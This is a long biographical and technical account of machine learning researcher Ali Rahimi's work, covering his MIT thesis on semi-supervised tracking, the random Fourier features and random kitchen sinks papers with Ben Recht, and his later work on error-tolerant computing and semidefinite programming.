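# Ali Rahimi: from MIT to Intel Research and Google

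## Doctoral work at MIT and the first papers with Ben Recht, 1999–2006

Ali Rahimi is a machine learning researcher who earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later worked at Intel's research labs and at Google. Most people in the field know him for the "random features" papers he wrote with Ben Recht and for a 2017 award talk in which he called machine learning "alchemy". The papers use random sampling to reduce the computation needed to train a family of prediction methods. Before any of this, he spent about seven years on tracking, which means working out where something is and which way it faces from a stream of sensor readings.

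### Regression, kernels and unlabelled data

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning to Transform Time Series with a Few Examples* (2005), Rahimi works on problems such as tracking a person's arm movements in a video of about 2,000 frames. Someone marks the shoulder, elbow and hand in a dozen frames, and a program has to find their positions in the rest. Each frame is an input x, a list of pixel values (307,200 for a 640-by-480 greyscale image), and the positions are the output y. Regression means finding a function that turns such inputs into numerical outputs, given example pairs.

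A dozen pairs is too few for ordinary regression, and Rahimi found that once he had labelled enough frames for it to work, he could do about as well by interpolating in time between the labelled frames, with no learning at all. Ordinary regression also ignores the other 1,988 frames, which are available without any labelling. The thesis is about semi-supervised learning, which learns from a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones.

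The functions in the thesis come from kernels. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two data points are. Rahimi mostly uses the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²), which equals 1 when two frames are identical and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ, at a rate set by σ. To be a kernel, a similarity score must equal an inner product (multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry, then add up) in some feature space. That space is often infinite-dimensional, but nobody has to write out the features.

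A kernel machine is a predictor of the form f(x) = Σ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where the xᵢ are the training points and the cᵢ are weights set during training. The best-known example is the support vector machine, which sorts points into two classes. The prediction for a new video frame combines the weights of the training frames it resembles. Training compares every point with every other, so 3,600 points require about 13 million kernel values, and the number grows with the square of the number of points. Random features were later developed to reduce this computation.

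### Tracking papers, 1999–2004

Rahimi came to this problem from computer vision. He had worked at Interval Research Corporation before graduate school, and ML Anthology's *Rahimi, Ali*, an online list of his conference papers, begins in 1999 with a paper on tracking pose in three dimensions. Michael Harville was the first author, and the co-authors included Trevor Darrell, who later supervised Rahimi's thesis at MIT. Pose means position and orientation, which for a rigid object such as a head can be described by six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation.

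The 1999 tracker needs images that record depth as well as brightness. A spot on the face should keep the same brightness from one frame to the next, and its depth reading should change by the distance the spot moves towards or away from the camera. Each pixel therefore gives two linear equations in the same six unknowns. There are far more equations than unknowns, so they are easy to solve by least squares, which chooses the values that make the total squared error smallest.

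Trackers like this measure the change between consecutive frames and add the changes up, so their errors accumulate too. Rahimi, Morency and Darrell (2001) measured this accumulated error in *Reducing Drift in Parametric Motion Tracking*, an MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory memo. They moved a 50-by-50-pixel window along a spiral path over an image. The average error per step was about 0.66 pixels, and after 626 frames the estimated position was about 55 pixels off.

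Their remedy was to compare each frame with the one just before it and with several earlier ones in which the object had nearly the same pose. These measurements disagree slightly, so the method estimates how uncertain each one is and then picks the set of poses that fits them all best. They liken this to letting a network of springs relax, where each measured change is a spring's natural length and its reliability is the spring's stiffness. With four anchor frames per image, the error on the spiral never exceeded 2.44 pixels and was 0.11 pixels near the end. They also tried the 1999 tracker on 800 frames of a head turning up to 80 degrees each way. The ordinary version had visibly drifted after about 600 frames, while the corrected one still put its pointer on the subject's nose whenever he faced forward again. The method relies on the target returning to earlier poses, so it helps little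 when a camera moves steadily into new territory.

In a 2004 paper with Brian Dunagan and Darrell, Rahimi set out to find the positions of ceiling cameras whose fields of view do not overlap. (ML Anthology gives that date; the thesis, which includes the paper as a chapter, gives 2005.) One person walks under the cameras, and the method then searches jointly for camera positions and a walking path that match what each camera recorded, assuming that people change velocity gradually. With four cameras mounted 3 to 4 metres apart, the estimates were off by 28 cm on average, and by 50 cm for two of the cameras. When the walker took a curved route, the method put two cameras 415 cm apart, close to the true distance of 423 cm, while extrapolating in a straight line gave 518 cm. In one case, the recovered map missed a sharp hallway turn that was outside every camera's view, until the researchers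 installed another camera nearby.

The papers share the problem of estimating an unobserved position from readings that only partly determine it. In the camera network, the missing information came from an assumption about how people move. The thesis uses the same assumption to make up for missing labels.

### The thesis

The title page of Rahimi's thesis, *Learning to transform time series with a few examples* (Rahimi, 2006), is dated "Feb 2005", but he submitted the work on 4 November 2005. MIT's library catalogue gives the date as February 2006, which is probably what the title page should say.

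Rahimi gives a short argument for why unlabelled frames do not help by themselves. Suppose the program can choose the missing outputs freely but is penalized when they differ from the function's predictions. It can set each missing output equal to the prediction, which removes the penalty, leaving ordinary regression on the labelled frames. Unlabelled data therefore carry information only if something restricts what the missing outputs can be. In tracking, an obvious restriction is that arms and heads have mass and do not jump about.

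The algorithm therefore looks for a function f and a full sequence of outputs y at the same time. For one output coordinate, say the horizontal position of a hand, it minimises

Σₜ (f(xₜ) − yₜ)² + λ₁ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − zᵢ)² + λ₂ yᵀΩy + λ₃ ‖f‖²

where t runs over all the frames, i runs over the labelled ones, and the λs are weights that the user sets.

- Σₜ (f(xₜ) − yₜ)² ties the function to the outputs that the algorithm fills in.
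- Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − zᵢ)² is the error on the labelled examples, where zᵢ is the label a person supplied.
- yᵀΩy penalises outputs that break the assumed dynamics. In the assumed model, position changes in proportion to velocity and velocity in proportion to acceleration, with some random noise at each step. The matrix Ω comes from that model, and the penalty is small for probable paths and large for jerky ones.
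- ‖f‖² penalises functions that vary sharply, so that similar frames get similar outputs.

The representer theorem turns the minimisation over every possible smooth function into a problem with finitely many unknowns. The best f must be a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points, labelled and unlabelled. Any component of f orthogonal to those kernels equals zero at every data point, so it increases ‖f‖² without improving the fit. The unknowns are therefore the weights and the missing outputs, and the whole expression is quadratic in them. Setting its derivatives to zero gives a system of linear equations, so the solution requires no iterative search and there is no risk of settling on a poor local one.

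Part of the saving comes from learning the mapping from image to pose. Earlier methods for identifying nonlinear systems learned the mapping from pose to image, which for video can take as many coefficients as there are pixels in the entire recording. However, learning from image to pose requires each reading to correspond to only one pose.

Rahimi's most convincing test uses the Sensetable, a flat surface 30 cm on a side with ten woven-in antennae that sense a radio frequency identification (RFID) tag. The signal strengths rise and fall like waves as the tag moves, so there is no simple way to convert them into a position. James Patten of the MIT Media Lab, who built the device out of parts from a toy, needed months to work out the mapping by hand. Rahimi labelled four points, one at each corner, and swept the tag around for about 400 seconds to collect some 3,600 unlabelled readings. In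 90 seconds, the algorithm recovered the tag's path with a root-mean-square error of about 1.3 cm, though Rahimi notes that nobody knew how accurate the reference path was. Regression on the four labelled points alone did not recover the path at all.

The arm video gave a similar result with 12 or 13 labelled frames (Rahimi gives both numbers). The estimated positions of two marked corners of the hand were off by 3.5 and 4.8 pixels on average, while regression on the labelled frames alone and interpolation between them were both off by 10 to 14 pixels. Rahimi measured these errors by adjusting each method's output on every fifth frame until it looked right, which is a less strict test than comparing it with independent labels. The unlabelled frames did not always help. In a video of a talking mouth, ordinary regression on the seven labelled frames did just as well.

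The error depends heavily on which frames the user labels. With only three labels on the arm video, a different choice could change it by as much as 16 pixels. The settings of the dynamics model hardly mattered, and 400 random choices of two of them, across seven orders of magnitude, changed the error by a few thousandths of a pixel. Other changes in the picture, such as a moving background or shifting light, do make the results worse. The Gaussian kernel compares frames pixel by pixel and doesn't identify edges or limbs, so scrambling the pixels of every frame in the same way would give the same result.

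### The start of the collaboration with Recht

In his acknowledgements, Rahimi calls the thesis "the result of a collaboration with Ben Recht" and describes that collaboration as his most fruitful up to then. Recht, then at the MIT Media Lab, had the idea of recalibrating the Sensetable with semi-supervised learning. Their first joint conference paper, with Darrell, was *Learning Appearance Manifolds from Video* in 2005. An appearance manifold is the set of all possible images of an object as its pose changes. It has few dimensions because pose has few, but it curves through a space with one dimension for every pixel.

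The journal version of the thesis work, Rahimi, Recht and Darrell (2007), *Learning to Transform Time Series with a Few Examples*, has the same title as the thesis. The publisher received it in February 2006 and put it online on 3 January 2007. In the manuscript, Rahimi, Recht and Darrell (2006) describe their main contribution as empirical. They argue that for many tracking problems, a few examples, a rough assumption about motion and a simple quadratic optimisation are enough, and that elaborate models prone to local minima are unnecessary. The experiments support this for scenes where one thing moves against a still background.

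In 2005 Rahimi, Recht and two other Media Lab students also measured how well aluminium foil helmets block radio signals. Recht told Gizmodo that the project began with "a really stupid idea". TV Technology's *MIT Research* reported that the helmets were not an effective shield and called the measurement techniques "somewhat suspect".

Rahimi and Recht also asked whether they could do without labels. With the labelled examples removed from the objective, the best answer is zero everywhere, because both penalties favour small outputs. In his thesis, Rahimi prevents this by requiring the outputs to average zero, have a fixed variance and be uncorrelated with one another. The problem then reduces to finding the eigenvectors of a matrix, which is also fast. Without labels to fix the axes, the answer can be flipped, rotated or rescaled. After a correction for this, the path recovered from the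 Sensetable was 2.1 cm off, compared with 1.1 cm for the version with four labels under the same correction. Isomap, a standard method that reconstructs a manifold from the distances between neighbouring points, was 3.4 cm off at best.

Rahimi and Recht published *Unsupervised Regression with Applications to Nonlinear System Identification* in 2006, this time without Darrell. Recht (2006) treats the label-free problem probabilistically in *Diffeomorphic Warping*, a set of slides from that August. Hidden points pass through an unknown smooth and invertible function, and the task is to find the inverse that makes the observed data most probable, given a model of how the hidden points move. Recht remarks that this model "can be very dumb" for the experiments. The exact problem is not convex, so a search can get stuck, and they instead solve an approximation that is again an eigenvalue problem.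 The slides credit the work jointly to "Ali Rahimi (Intel)". Recht's open questions include why this kind of identification is easy when the function can grow with the data and hard when it has a fixed set of parameters.

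## Intel Research and the random features papers, 2006–2009

Rahimi had joined Intel by August 2006, and his papers from 2007 list his address as Intel Research Seattle. Recht had moved to the California Institute of Technology. In 2007 and 2008 they wrote three papers on replacing part of a computationally demanding optimisation with random choices. The 2007 paper won the NeurIPS Test of Time award ten years later.

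Rahimi and Recht described the origin of their random features work in *Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks*, a December 2017 post on Recht's blog. Deep learning had just become competitive with linear methods on large datasets, and people at the 2006 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS) wondered how it would compare with kernel machines, but nobody could train a kernel machine on that much data. Rahimi and Recht were both working on randomized algorithms, which make random choices to save computation and come with a guarantee that holds with high probability. They settled on a method in two emails.

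### Why kernel machines scale badly

Because a kernel machine compares every pair of training points, a million points require 10¹² kernel values, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Computing time grows even faster than memory. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, report that for kernel ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on n points, memory grows as n² and time as n³. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, wrote that training a support vector machine on half a million examples might take days on the most powerful workstation. Prediction is slow too, because the machine has to compare each new point with much of the training set.

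A linear method needs much less memory and computation. If each point is a list of D numbers, the training table has n × D entries and fitting takes about nD² steps. For a million points and D = 500, that means 5×10⁸ entries, or 4 gigabytes, and 2.5×10¹¹ steps instead of 10¹⁸. But a linear method can only fit a flat surface to the numbers it is given.

Rahimi and Recht therefore looked for a map z that turns an input x into D numbers, so that the inner product z(x)·z(y) is close to k(x, y). A linear method applied to z(x) then does roughly what the kernel machine does. Other researchers had approximated the kernel matrix, for example by keeping only some of its rows or entries. Rahimi and Recht approximated the kernel function itself, so they could fix z before seeing any data.

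### Random Fourier features

The method works for shift-invariant kernels, whose value depends only on the difference x − y. The Gaussian kernel is one. Bochner's theorem, a classical result in harmonic analysis, states that a continuous function k(x − y) is a kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. In other words, it must be possible to build k by adding up waves of different frequencies ω, none of them with a negative weight. If k(0) = 1, the weights add up to 1 and form a probability distribution p(ω). Carnegie Mellon's *Random Feature Machines, a.k.a. Random Kitchen Sinks* (2021), a set of lecture notes, gives the theorem in terms of cosines:

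k(x − y) = ∫ p(ω) cos(ω·(x − y)) dω

The right-hand side is the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over frequencies ω drawn from p, so sampling frequencies from p gives an estimate of it. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), p is the standard normal distribution, which an ordinary random number generator can sample.

Each of these cosines still involves both points, whereas a linear method needs features of one point at a time. To separate them, draw a random phase b uniformly between 0 and 2π and use the identity

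2 cos(ω·x + b) cos(ω·y + b) = cos(ω·(x − y)) + cos(ω·(x + y) + 2b)

Averaged over b, the last term is zero, and the other term averages to the kernel. So √2·cos(ω·x + b) is a usable feature, though a single one gives a very noisy estimate. Drawing D frequencies and phases reduces the noise:

z(x) = √(2/D) · [cos(ω₁·x + b₁), …, cos(ω_D·x + b_D)]

The inner product z(x)·z(y) is the average of D separate estimates of k(x, y). The last step is ridge regression on z(x). To publicise the method, Rahimi and Recht showed that it fits in five lines of MATLAB. *How does a random kitchen sink work?* (2018), by datacool, reproduces those lines.

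For two points at distance 1, the true value of the Gaussian kernel above is exp(−1/2), or 0.607. In *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, Sutherland and Schneider (2015) derive the variance of the estimate as [1 + ½k(2Δ) − k(Δ)²]/D, where Δ = x − y. Since k(2Δ) is 0.135 and k(Δ)² is 0.368, the variance is 0.70/D. The standard error is therefore about 0.084 with D = 100 and 0.0084 with D = 10,000, so one more decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many features.

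Rahimi and Recht also give a version without phases that uses both cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each frequency. This removes the unwanted term, but 100 features then cover only 50 frequencies. For the Gaussian kernel, Sutherland and Schneider proved that these pairs are always more accurate for the same number of features. In the example, the pairs lower the standard error from 0.084 to 0.063. For two identical points, they give exactly 1, while 100 features with phases are typically off by 0.07.

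Many people used the noisier version anyway, including Rahimi and Recht in their later papers. In 2015, Sutherland and Schneider knew of three machine learning libraries that included the method, and all three used the noisier version. They also checked the first 100 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the original. Fifteen used pairs, 14 used phases, and none discussed the choice.

### Random binning features

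The 2007 paper also gives a way to build z from grids. The method places marks on the number line at a spacing of δ and shifts them all by the same random amount, dividing the line into bins. Two points x and y then share a bin with probability 1 − |x − y|/δ, or never if they are more than δ apart. The spacing is also random, drawn from the distribution p(δ) = δk″(δ), where k″ is the second derivative of the kernel. This choice makes the overall probability of sharing a bin equal k(x, y). For the Laplacian kernel exp(−|x − y|), the distribution is δe^(−δ).

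When the input has several dimensions, the method draws a separate grid for each, and the probabilities that two points share a bin multiply across dimensions. The features record which bin a point falls in for each of P independent sets of grids, and the fraction of sets in which two points share a bin approximates the kernel. This does not work for the Gaussian kernel, because its second derivative is negative at short distances and cannot serve as a probability.

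### The 2007 experiments

Rahimi and Recht presented the paper as a spotlight at NIPS 2007. They had run ridge regression with both kinds of features on five standard datasets. They compared the results mainly with those of the Core Vector Machine, a fast approximate way of training support vector machines, and also listed results for exact or subsampled support vector machines. Errors are the percentage of test points misclassified, except in the two regression tasks (CPU and Census), where they are the root-mean-square error relative to the size of the true values.

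| Dataset (training points) | Fourier features | Binning features | Core Vector Machine | Other SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (6,500) | 3.6%, 20 s | 5.3%, 3 min | 5.5%, 51 s | 11%, 31 s |
| Census (18,000) | 5%, 36 s | 7.5%, 19 min | 8.8%, 7.5 min | 9%, 13 min |
| Adult (32,000) | 14.9%, 9 s | 15.3%, 1.5 min | 14.8%, 73 min | 15.1%, 7 min |
| Forest Cover (522,000) | 11.6%, 71 min | 2.2%, 25 min | 2.3%, 7.5 h | 2.2%, 44 h |
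| KDDCUP99 (4,900,000) | 7.3%, 1.5 min | 7.3%, 35 min | 6.2%, 1.4 s | 8.3%, under 1 s |

The clearest gain was on the Adult dataset, where 500 Fourier features came within 0.1 percentage points of the Core Vector Machine's error and cut the computation from 73 minutes to 9 seconds. On Forest Cover, even 5,000 Fourier features did badly, while binning matched the exact support vector machine's error in under half an hour instead of 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht explain that Fourier features are smooth and suit problems where the answer changes gradually between examples, while binning preserves information about which points are close together, which helps when the predictor more or less has to memorise the training set.

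KDDCUP99, a network intrusion dataset, is a weak benchmark despite its size. Rahimi and Recht noted in a footnote that 50 randomly chosen training examples are enough for an error of about 8%. The Core Vector Machine's error rose from 6.2% to 18% when they shuffled the training data.

The CPU and Census results look almost too good, since an approximation has no obvious reason to beat an exact method by so much. Part of the gap may arise because support vector machines minimise a different error from least squares. Rahimi and Recht list the rival programs whose published results they reproduced, but the list does not include the exact methods used on these two datasets.

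### The puzzle about the number of features

The theory in the 2007 paper did not explain these results. Its main guarantee covers all pairs of points in a region at once. The probability that the worst error in the kernel reaches ε is at most

256 (σₚ·diam/ε)² exp(−Dε²/(4(d + 2)))

where d is the number of input dimensions, diam is the diameter of the region, σₚ measures how sharply the kernel curves at zero, and D counts frequencies, each with its sine and cosine. Adult has 123 dimensions. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives a probability below 1 only when D is above roughly 277,000, and Rahimi and Recht had used 500.

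Loose constants are part of the reason. Sutherland and Schneider reduced the 256 to 66 and tightened the exponent, but their version still requires more than 100,000 frequencies in this case. Even for a single pair of points, the exact variance formula still requires about 28,000 features in the worked example to bring two standard errors down to 0.01. By Rahimi and Recht's bound, approximating the kernel accurately took tens of thousands of features, yet a few hundred predicted well, so good predictions evidently did not depend on an accurate kernel. They admitted in 2017 that this discrepancy had bothered them.

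### Dropping the kernel

Recht (2008) listed a joint paper in preparation, "On the power of randomized shallow belief networks", in his April lecture slides, *Approximation Theory*. In two papers that appeared that year, Rahimi and Recht asked whether a weighted sum of random functions can approximate the function one wants to learn, which is an easier requirement than matching every kernel value.

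*Uniform Approximation of Functions with Random Bases* appeared at the Allerton conference in September 2008. According to Sutherland and Schneider's summary of this part of the work, it bounds the distance between any function in a kernel's function space and the nearest function that the random features can produce.

In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), Rahimi and Recht go further, with a method that needs no kernel. The abstract opens with an old hacker story about two MIT computer scientists. In it, Gerald Sussman is wiring a neural network at random so that it will have no preconceptions, and Marvin Minsky closes his eyes "so that the room will be empty". Randomly wired networks do have preconceptions, which the paper's theorem makes explicit as the choice of functions and the distribution they come from.

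The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a family of functions φ(x; w) with values between −1 and 1, and draw K parameter settings w₁, …, w_K from a distribution p.
2. Compute φ(x; w₁), …, φ(x; w_K) for every training point.
3. Leave the w's alone and fit only the weights α in f(x) = Σ αₖφ(x; wₖ).

Fitting the weights is a convex problem, so it has no poor local solutions, and with squared error it is ordinary least squares. Tuning the w's as well would take most of the computation, so the method draws them at random instead.

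The guarantee compares the result with the best function of the form f(x) = ∫ α(w)φ(x; w) dw for which |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w) everywhere. With m training points, the expected loss on new data exceeds that of the best such function by at most a constant times

(1/√m + 1/√K) · LC · √(log 1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. L measures how fast the loss can change with the prediction. The 1/√m term is the usual price of learning from a finite sample, and 1/√K is the price of using K random functions.

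The 1/√K term comes from applying the earlier sampling argument to the target function f. Since f is an integral over w, it equals the average of (α(w)/p(w))·φ(x; w) over w drawn from p. The condition on α keeps every term in that average below C in size, so the average of K random terms is typically within about C/√K of f. The condition also excludes functions with large weights on values of w that p rarely produces.

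Unlike the 2007 bound, this one does not contain the number of input dimensions, although a hard high-dimensional problem may need a large C. It explains why a poor approximation of the kernel need not spoil the predictions, but not why a few hundred features should be enough, since 1/√500 is still 0.045 before multiplying by L and C. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* notes that greedy methods, which pick each function carefully, had already achieved the 1/√K rate for a larger class of targets than this bound covers. Rahimi and Recht concede that experiments are the most reliable way to find out whether their smaller class is rich enough.

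Rahimi and Recht compared the method with Adaboost, which builds a classifier by adding one chosen simple rule at a time. Both methods used decision stumps, rules that only check whether one input is above a threshold. Rahimi and Recht picked each stump's input uniformly at random and drew its threshold from a normal distribution, using the same settings for every dataset after rescaling the inputs. On Adult, KDDCUP99 and a human activity dataset, their method needed more stumps to match Adaboost's accuracy but reached a given error between ten and a thousand times faster. The activity data are a demanding test because about 200 of the 223 inputs are irrelevant, which makes roughly nine in ten random stumps useless, but accuracy still caught up with Adaboost's as the number of stumps grew.

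In the abstract of a later talk, *Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi describes the general recipe as randomising over most of the variables in an optimisation and solving for the rest. He writes that randomised versions of Adaboost and support vector machines can fit millions of points within minutes "with almost no loss in classification accuracy". That agrees with the Adult results, but on Forest Cover, Fourier features had five times the error of the exact support vector machine.

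### Earlier versions of the idea and later research

Researchers had used fixed random weights before Rahimi and Recht, who trace them to the randomly connected units in the earliest neural networks. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (2019) traces them from Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron through several later revivals. The closest precedent is probably the random vector functional-link net, which Yoh-Han Pao, Gwang-Hoon Park and Dejan Sobajic described in 1994. The statistician Cosma Shalizi calls it "at the least a highly similar idea, if not in fact formally identical" in his annotated bibliography *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* (2021). Rahimi and Recht contributed the link from a kernel to the distribution of the random weights, and the error bounds.

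Liu and colleagues divide later theory into work on how many features it takes to approximate the kernel well and work on how many it takes to predict as well as the exact kernel machine. Other researchers made the features faster to compute. Computing D Fourier features of an input with d dimensions takes about D × d multiplications. (The 2007 paper gives the number of operations for a prediction as D + d, which is too low for Fourier features.) Replacing the random matrix of frequencies with a product of structured matrices reduces the number of multiplications to about D log d.

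Researchers now also use random features to study neural networks. A random features model is a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, so it is much easier to analyse than a fully trained network. Liu and colleagues describe how theorists use it to investigate networks with more parameters than training points, including these networks' ability to fit random labels.

Recent papers also use random features inside neural networks. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) applies random Fourier features to attention, the step in which a language model scores how relevant earlier words are to the current one. The score is exp(q·k) for two vectors q and k. The paper derives that the best spread for the random frequencies varies with the angle θ between the vectors. For vectors of length 1, it is tan(θ/2), which is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they are at right angles.

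Noise remains a limitation. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) uses random cosines and sines in a network's ordinary feed-forward layers, and finds that the variance of its estimates grows exponentially with ‖x + w‖², the squared length of the sum of two input vectors. *Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation* (2025) proves that networks built from N random kernels have a mean squared error of order 1/N. The root mean squared error is therefore of order 1/√N, the same rate that Rahimi and Recht had in 2008.

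### The Intel patent

Intel patented part of the 2007 work as *Method and system of creating an approximate kernel matrix to train a kernel machine* (US patent 7,877,339), issued on 25 January 2011. Patent Leaderboard's *Ali Rahimi* lists no co-inventors for it. The same record includes an MIT cryptography patent that he shares with Recht and Neil Gershenfeld, which ties the record to this Rahimi. The Intel patent's abstract describes the binning method, which divides the training data with axis-aligned grids and uses the result in place of the kernel matrix. The abstract does not mention the Fourier features that most of the later research builds on.

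## Optimization and low-power computing at Intel Labs Berkeley, and the years before Google

By 2010 Rahimi had moved from Intel's Seattle laboratory to the one in Berkeley, California. According to the biography beside his *Random Kitchen Sinks* talk on Microsoft Research's website, he was a senior research scientist and ran the Power Aware Perception research program. In the talk's abstract, he said he would describe a related way to build numerical algorithms that run reliably on unreliable processors. These processors make errors because they run at subthreshold voltages, which are too low for transistors to switch on properly.

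### Computing on processors that make errors

Lowering a processor's voltage saves power, but signals then take longer to pass through its circuits. If a result is not ready when the clock ticks, the processor stores a wrong number. Manufacturers prevent these timing errors by setting the voltage high enough for the worst conditions a chip might face, which wastes power the rest of the time. *A numerical optimization-based methodology for application robustification* (Sloan, Kesler and colleagues, 2010) proposed letting the errors happen and dealing with them in software.

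Rahimi is the last of the paper's four authors. The bibliographic record gives no affiliation for him, but the paper's idea is so close to the one in his talk that he is almost certainly the same person. Sloan (2011) thanks him for "immense help" in a master's thesis with the same title.

Their method rewrites a problem as minimising a function and runs gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill. An ordinary sorting program makes each comparison once, so a wrong comparison stays wrong. In gradient descent, later steps can correct an earlier error, as long as the steps point downhill on average. If the errors in the gradient average to zero and have limited variance, the expected distance from the minimum value after i steps falls as 1/√i on a convex function, or as 1/i if the function also curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.

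Sorting can be turned into an optimisation problem. Multiplying the numbers in a list by 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order, and adding the results gives the largest total when the list is sorted from smallest to largest. For example, the list (3, 1, 2) gives 3 + 2 + 6 = 11, while the sorted list (1, 2, 3) gives 14. The method represents an ordering as a table of zeros and ones, allows fractions in the table, and adds a penalty if any row or column sums to more than 1. Gradient descent can then search for the best table.

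Sloan tested this on a reprogrammable chip that emulated a simple processor and flipped random bits in the results of its arithmetic. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, gradient descent sorted every list correctly even at high error rates. The basic method succeeded less than half the time at matching the nodes of a small graph. With four refinements it succeeded every time, even when half of all arithmetic operations were faulty. One of the refinements starts with a QR decomposition, a standard matrix calculation that Sloan elsewhere calls "disastrously unstable" under this kind of noise, so the decomposition presumably needs reliable hardware.

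Each list had five numbers, and the program took 10,000 gradient steps to sort one. Sloan also assumed that the processor carries out some operations without error, including updating the solution and checking whether to stop. The theory requires errors to average out to zero, and there is no obvious reason why errors from flipped bits would. The evidence for saving energy comes from least squares problems, where a faster method related to gradient descent needed only ten steps. At reduced voltage, it used less energy than the standard methods for every accuracy target it could reach. Sloan says that the thesis explores only the potential upside.

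### Semidefinite programs, two variables at a time

Ariel Kleiner, Rahimi and Michael Jordan published *Random Conic Pursuit for Semidefinite Programming* at NIPS in 2010. Their algorithm uses randomness deliberately, whereas the randomness in Sloan's experiments came from the hardware. Kleiner and Jordan were at the University of California, Berkeley.

Solving a semidefinite program means finding a symmetric d × d matrix X that minimises a convex function f(X) subject to convex constraints gⱼ(X) ≤ 0. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Kernel matrices have this property, as do covariance matrices, which describe how measurements vary together. Researchers often arrive at a semidefinite program by relaxing a problem that is too hard to solve directly, so even its exact solution is only an approximate answer to the original problem.

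The standard solvers, called interior point methods, are very accurate but need a lot of memory. A matrix with 500 rows has about 125,000 separate entries to choose. Random Conic Pursuit starts from any X that satisfies the constraints and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random vector x and form the matrix Y = xxᵀ, which is always positive semidefinite.
2. Find the two numbers α and β, neither of them negative, that minimise f(αY + βX) while satisfying the constraints.
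3. Replace X with αY + βX, and adjust the distribution of x so that future draws of Y equal the new X on average, apart from a small correction for numerical stability.

Suppose X is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the draw is x = (1, 2). Then Y has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new matrix has rows (α + β, 2α) and (2α, 4α + β). Each step has only two unknowns, α and β, however large the matrix is, and a simple bisection search can find them.

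X always stays in the permitted set because adding positive multiples of two positive semidefinite matrices gives another positive semidefinite matrix. The solution also never gets worse, because the algorithm can always keep the old X by choosing α = 0 and β = 1. However, the method needs a valid starting point and cannot handle equality constraints in general. With some constraints, it might also get stuck at the edge of the permitted set.

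Kleiner and colleagues proved a convergence rate for problems where positive semidefiniteness is the only constraint. If the gradient of f does not change too abruptly and X stays within a bounded distance of the optimum X\*, then after t steps

E f(Xₜ) − f(X\*) ≤ (1/t) · max(ΓL, f(X₀) − f(X\*))

where L limits how fast the gradient can change and Γ is a constant that does not depend on t. The proof compares the algorithm's choice of α and β with a cruder choice that moves X a fraction 1/t of the way towards X\* on average. The algorithm picks the best α and β, so it does at least as well. (With steps of 1/t, the recursion in the proof actually gives only (log t)/t, but steps of 2/(t + 1) restore the 1/t rate.) One more decimal place of accuracy therefore takes about ten times as many steps. The constant Γ may grow quickly with the size of the matrix, and the theorem does not cover the constrained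 problems in the experiments.

Random Conic Pursuit closely follows the recipe Rahimi described in his talk, which was to randomise over most of the variables and optimise over the rest. Random kitchen sinks draws all its functions first and then fits their weights together. The equivalent here would be to draw thousands of matrices Y at once and solve for their weights, which is a linear program if f and the constraints are linear. According to the abstract of Rahimi's talk, such randomised linear programs solve very large semidefinite programs quickly. Kleiner and colleagues found that drawing the matrices all at once required so many of them that the method lost any advantage over interior point methods. Random Conic Pursuit instead draws one matrix at a time, which gives up the best combination of weights but makes it practical to use far more draws.

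They compared the method with SeDuMi, a widely used interior point solver, and with a more specialised program for each of three tasks. Metric learning finds a distance measure that puts similar data points close together. Sparse principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few measurements that account for much of the variation in a dataset. Maximum variance unfolding finds a kernel matrix that flattens a curved set of points.

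| Task and size | Measure | SeDuMi | Random Conic Pursuit (two trials or average) | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric learning, d = 100 | Time to rank over 99% of distances correctly | 636 s | 143 s, 148 s | 42 s |
| Metric learning, d = 400 | Same | Impractical | 2,128 s, 2,227 s | 1,143 s |
| Sparse PCA, d = 120 | Objective after 4 hours (lower is better) | −10.25 | −9.98, −10.02 | −10.24 |
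| Sparse PCA, d = 500 | Same | Failed | −6.95, −6.54 | −11.61 |
| Unfolding, 400 points | Time to converge | 97 s | 26 s | Failed |
| Unfolding, 800 points | Same | Failed | 115 s | Failed |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from unfolding. With 400 points, Random Conic Pursuit came within 0.4% of SeDuMi's objective in about a quarter of the time, and with 800 points SeDuMi ran out of memory. The specialised method for unfolding was plain gradient descent, which the paper calls a straw man. In metric learning, the specialised program usually reached a good ranking sooner, but Random Conic Pursuit ended with better objective values.

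The sparse PCA results are much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Kleiner and colleagues call the solutions useful because many of their entries are close to zero. But the gap between the method and the specialised solver grew from about 2% at d = 120 to 7% at d = 200, and to at least 40% at d = 500. The method can run on problems where SeDuMi fails, but this is an advantage only if the answer is good enough to use, and four hours was evidently too short for the largest of these problems.

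Other researchers have since gone much further with large semidefinite programs. Tropp, Fercoq and colleagues use random compression to reduce both storage and arithmetic. Their algorithm can run on a laptop with a matrix of more than 10¹³ entries (over three million rows).

### Splitting problems instead of randomizing them

Rahimi also returned to semi-supervised learning, the subject of his thesis. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Max-Margin Graph Cuts* (Kveton, Valko and colleagues, 2010), on which he was the third of four authors, splits the task into two problems that are each easy to solve exactly, without random sampling.

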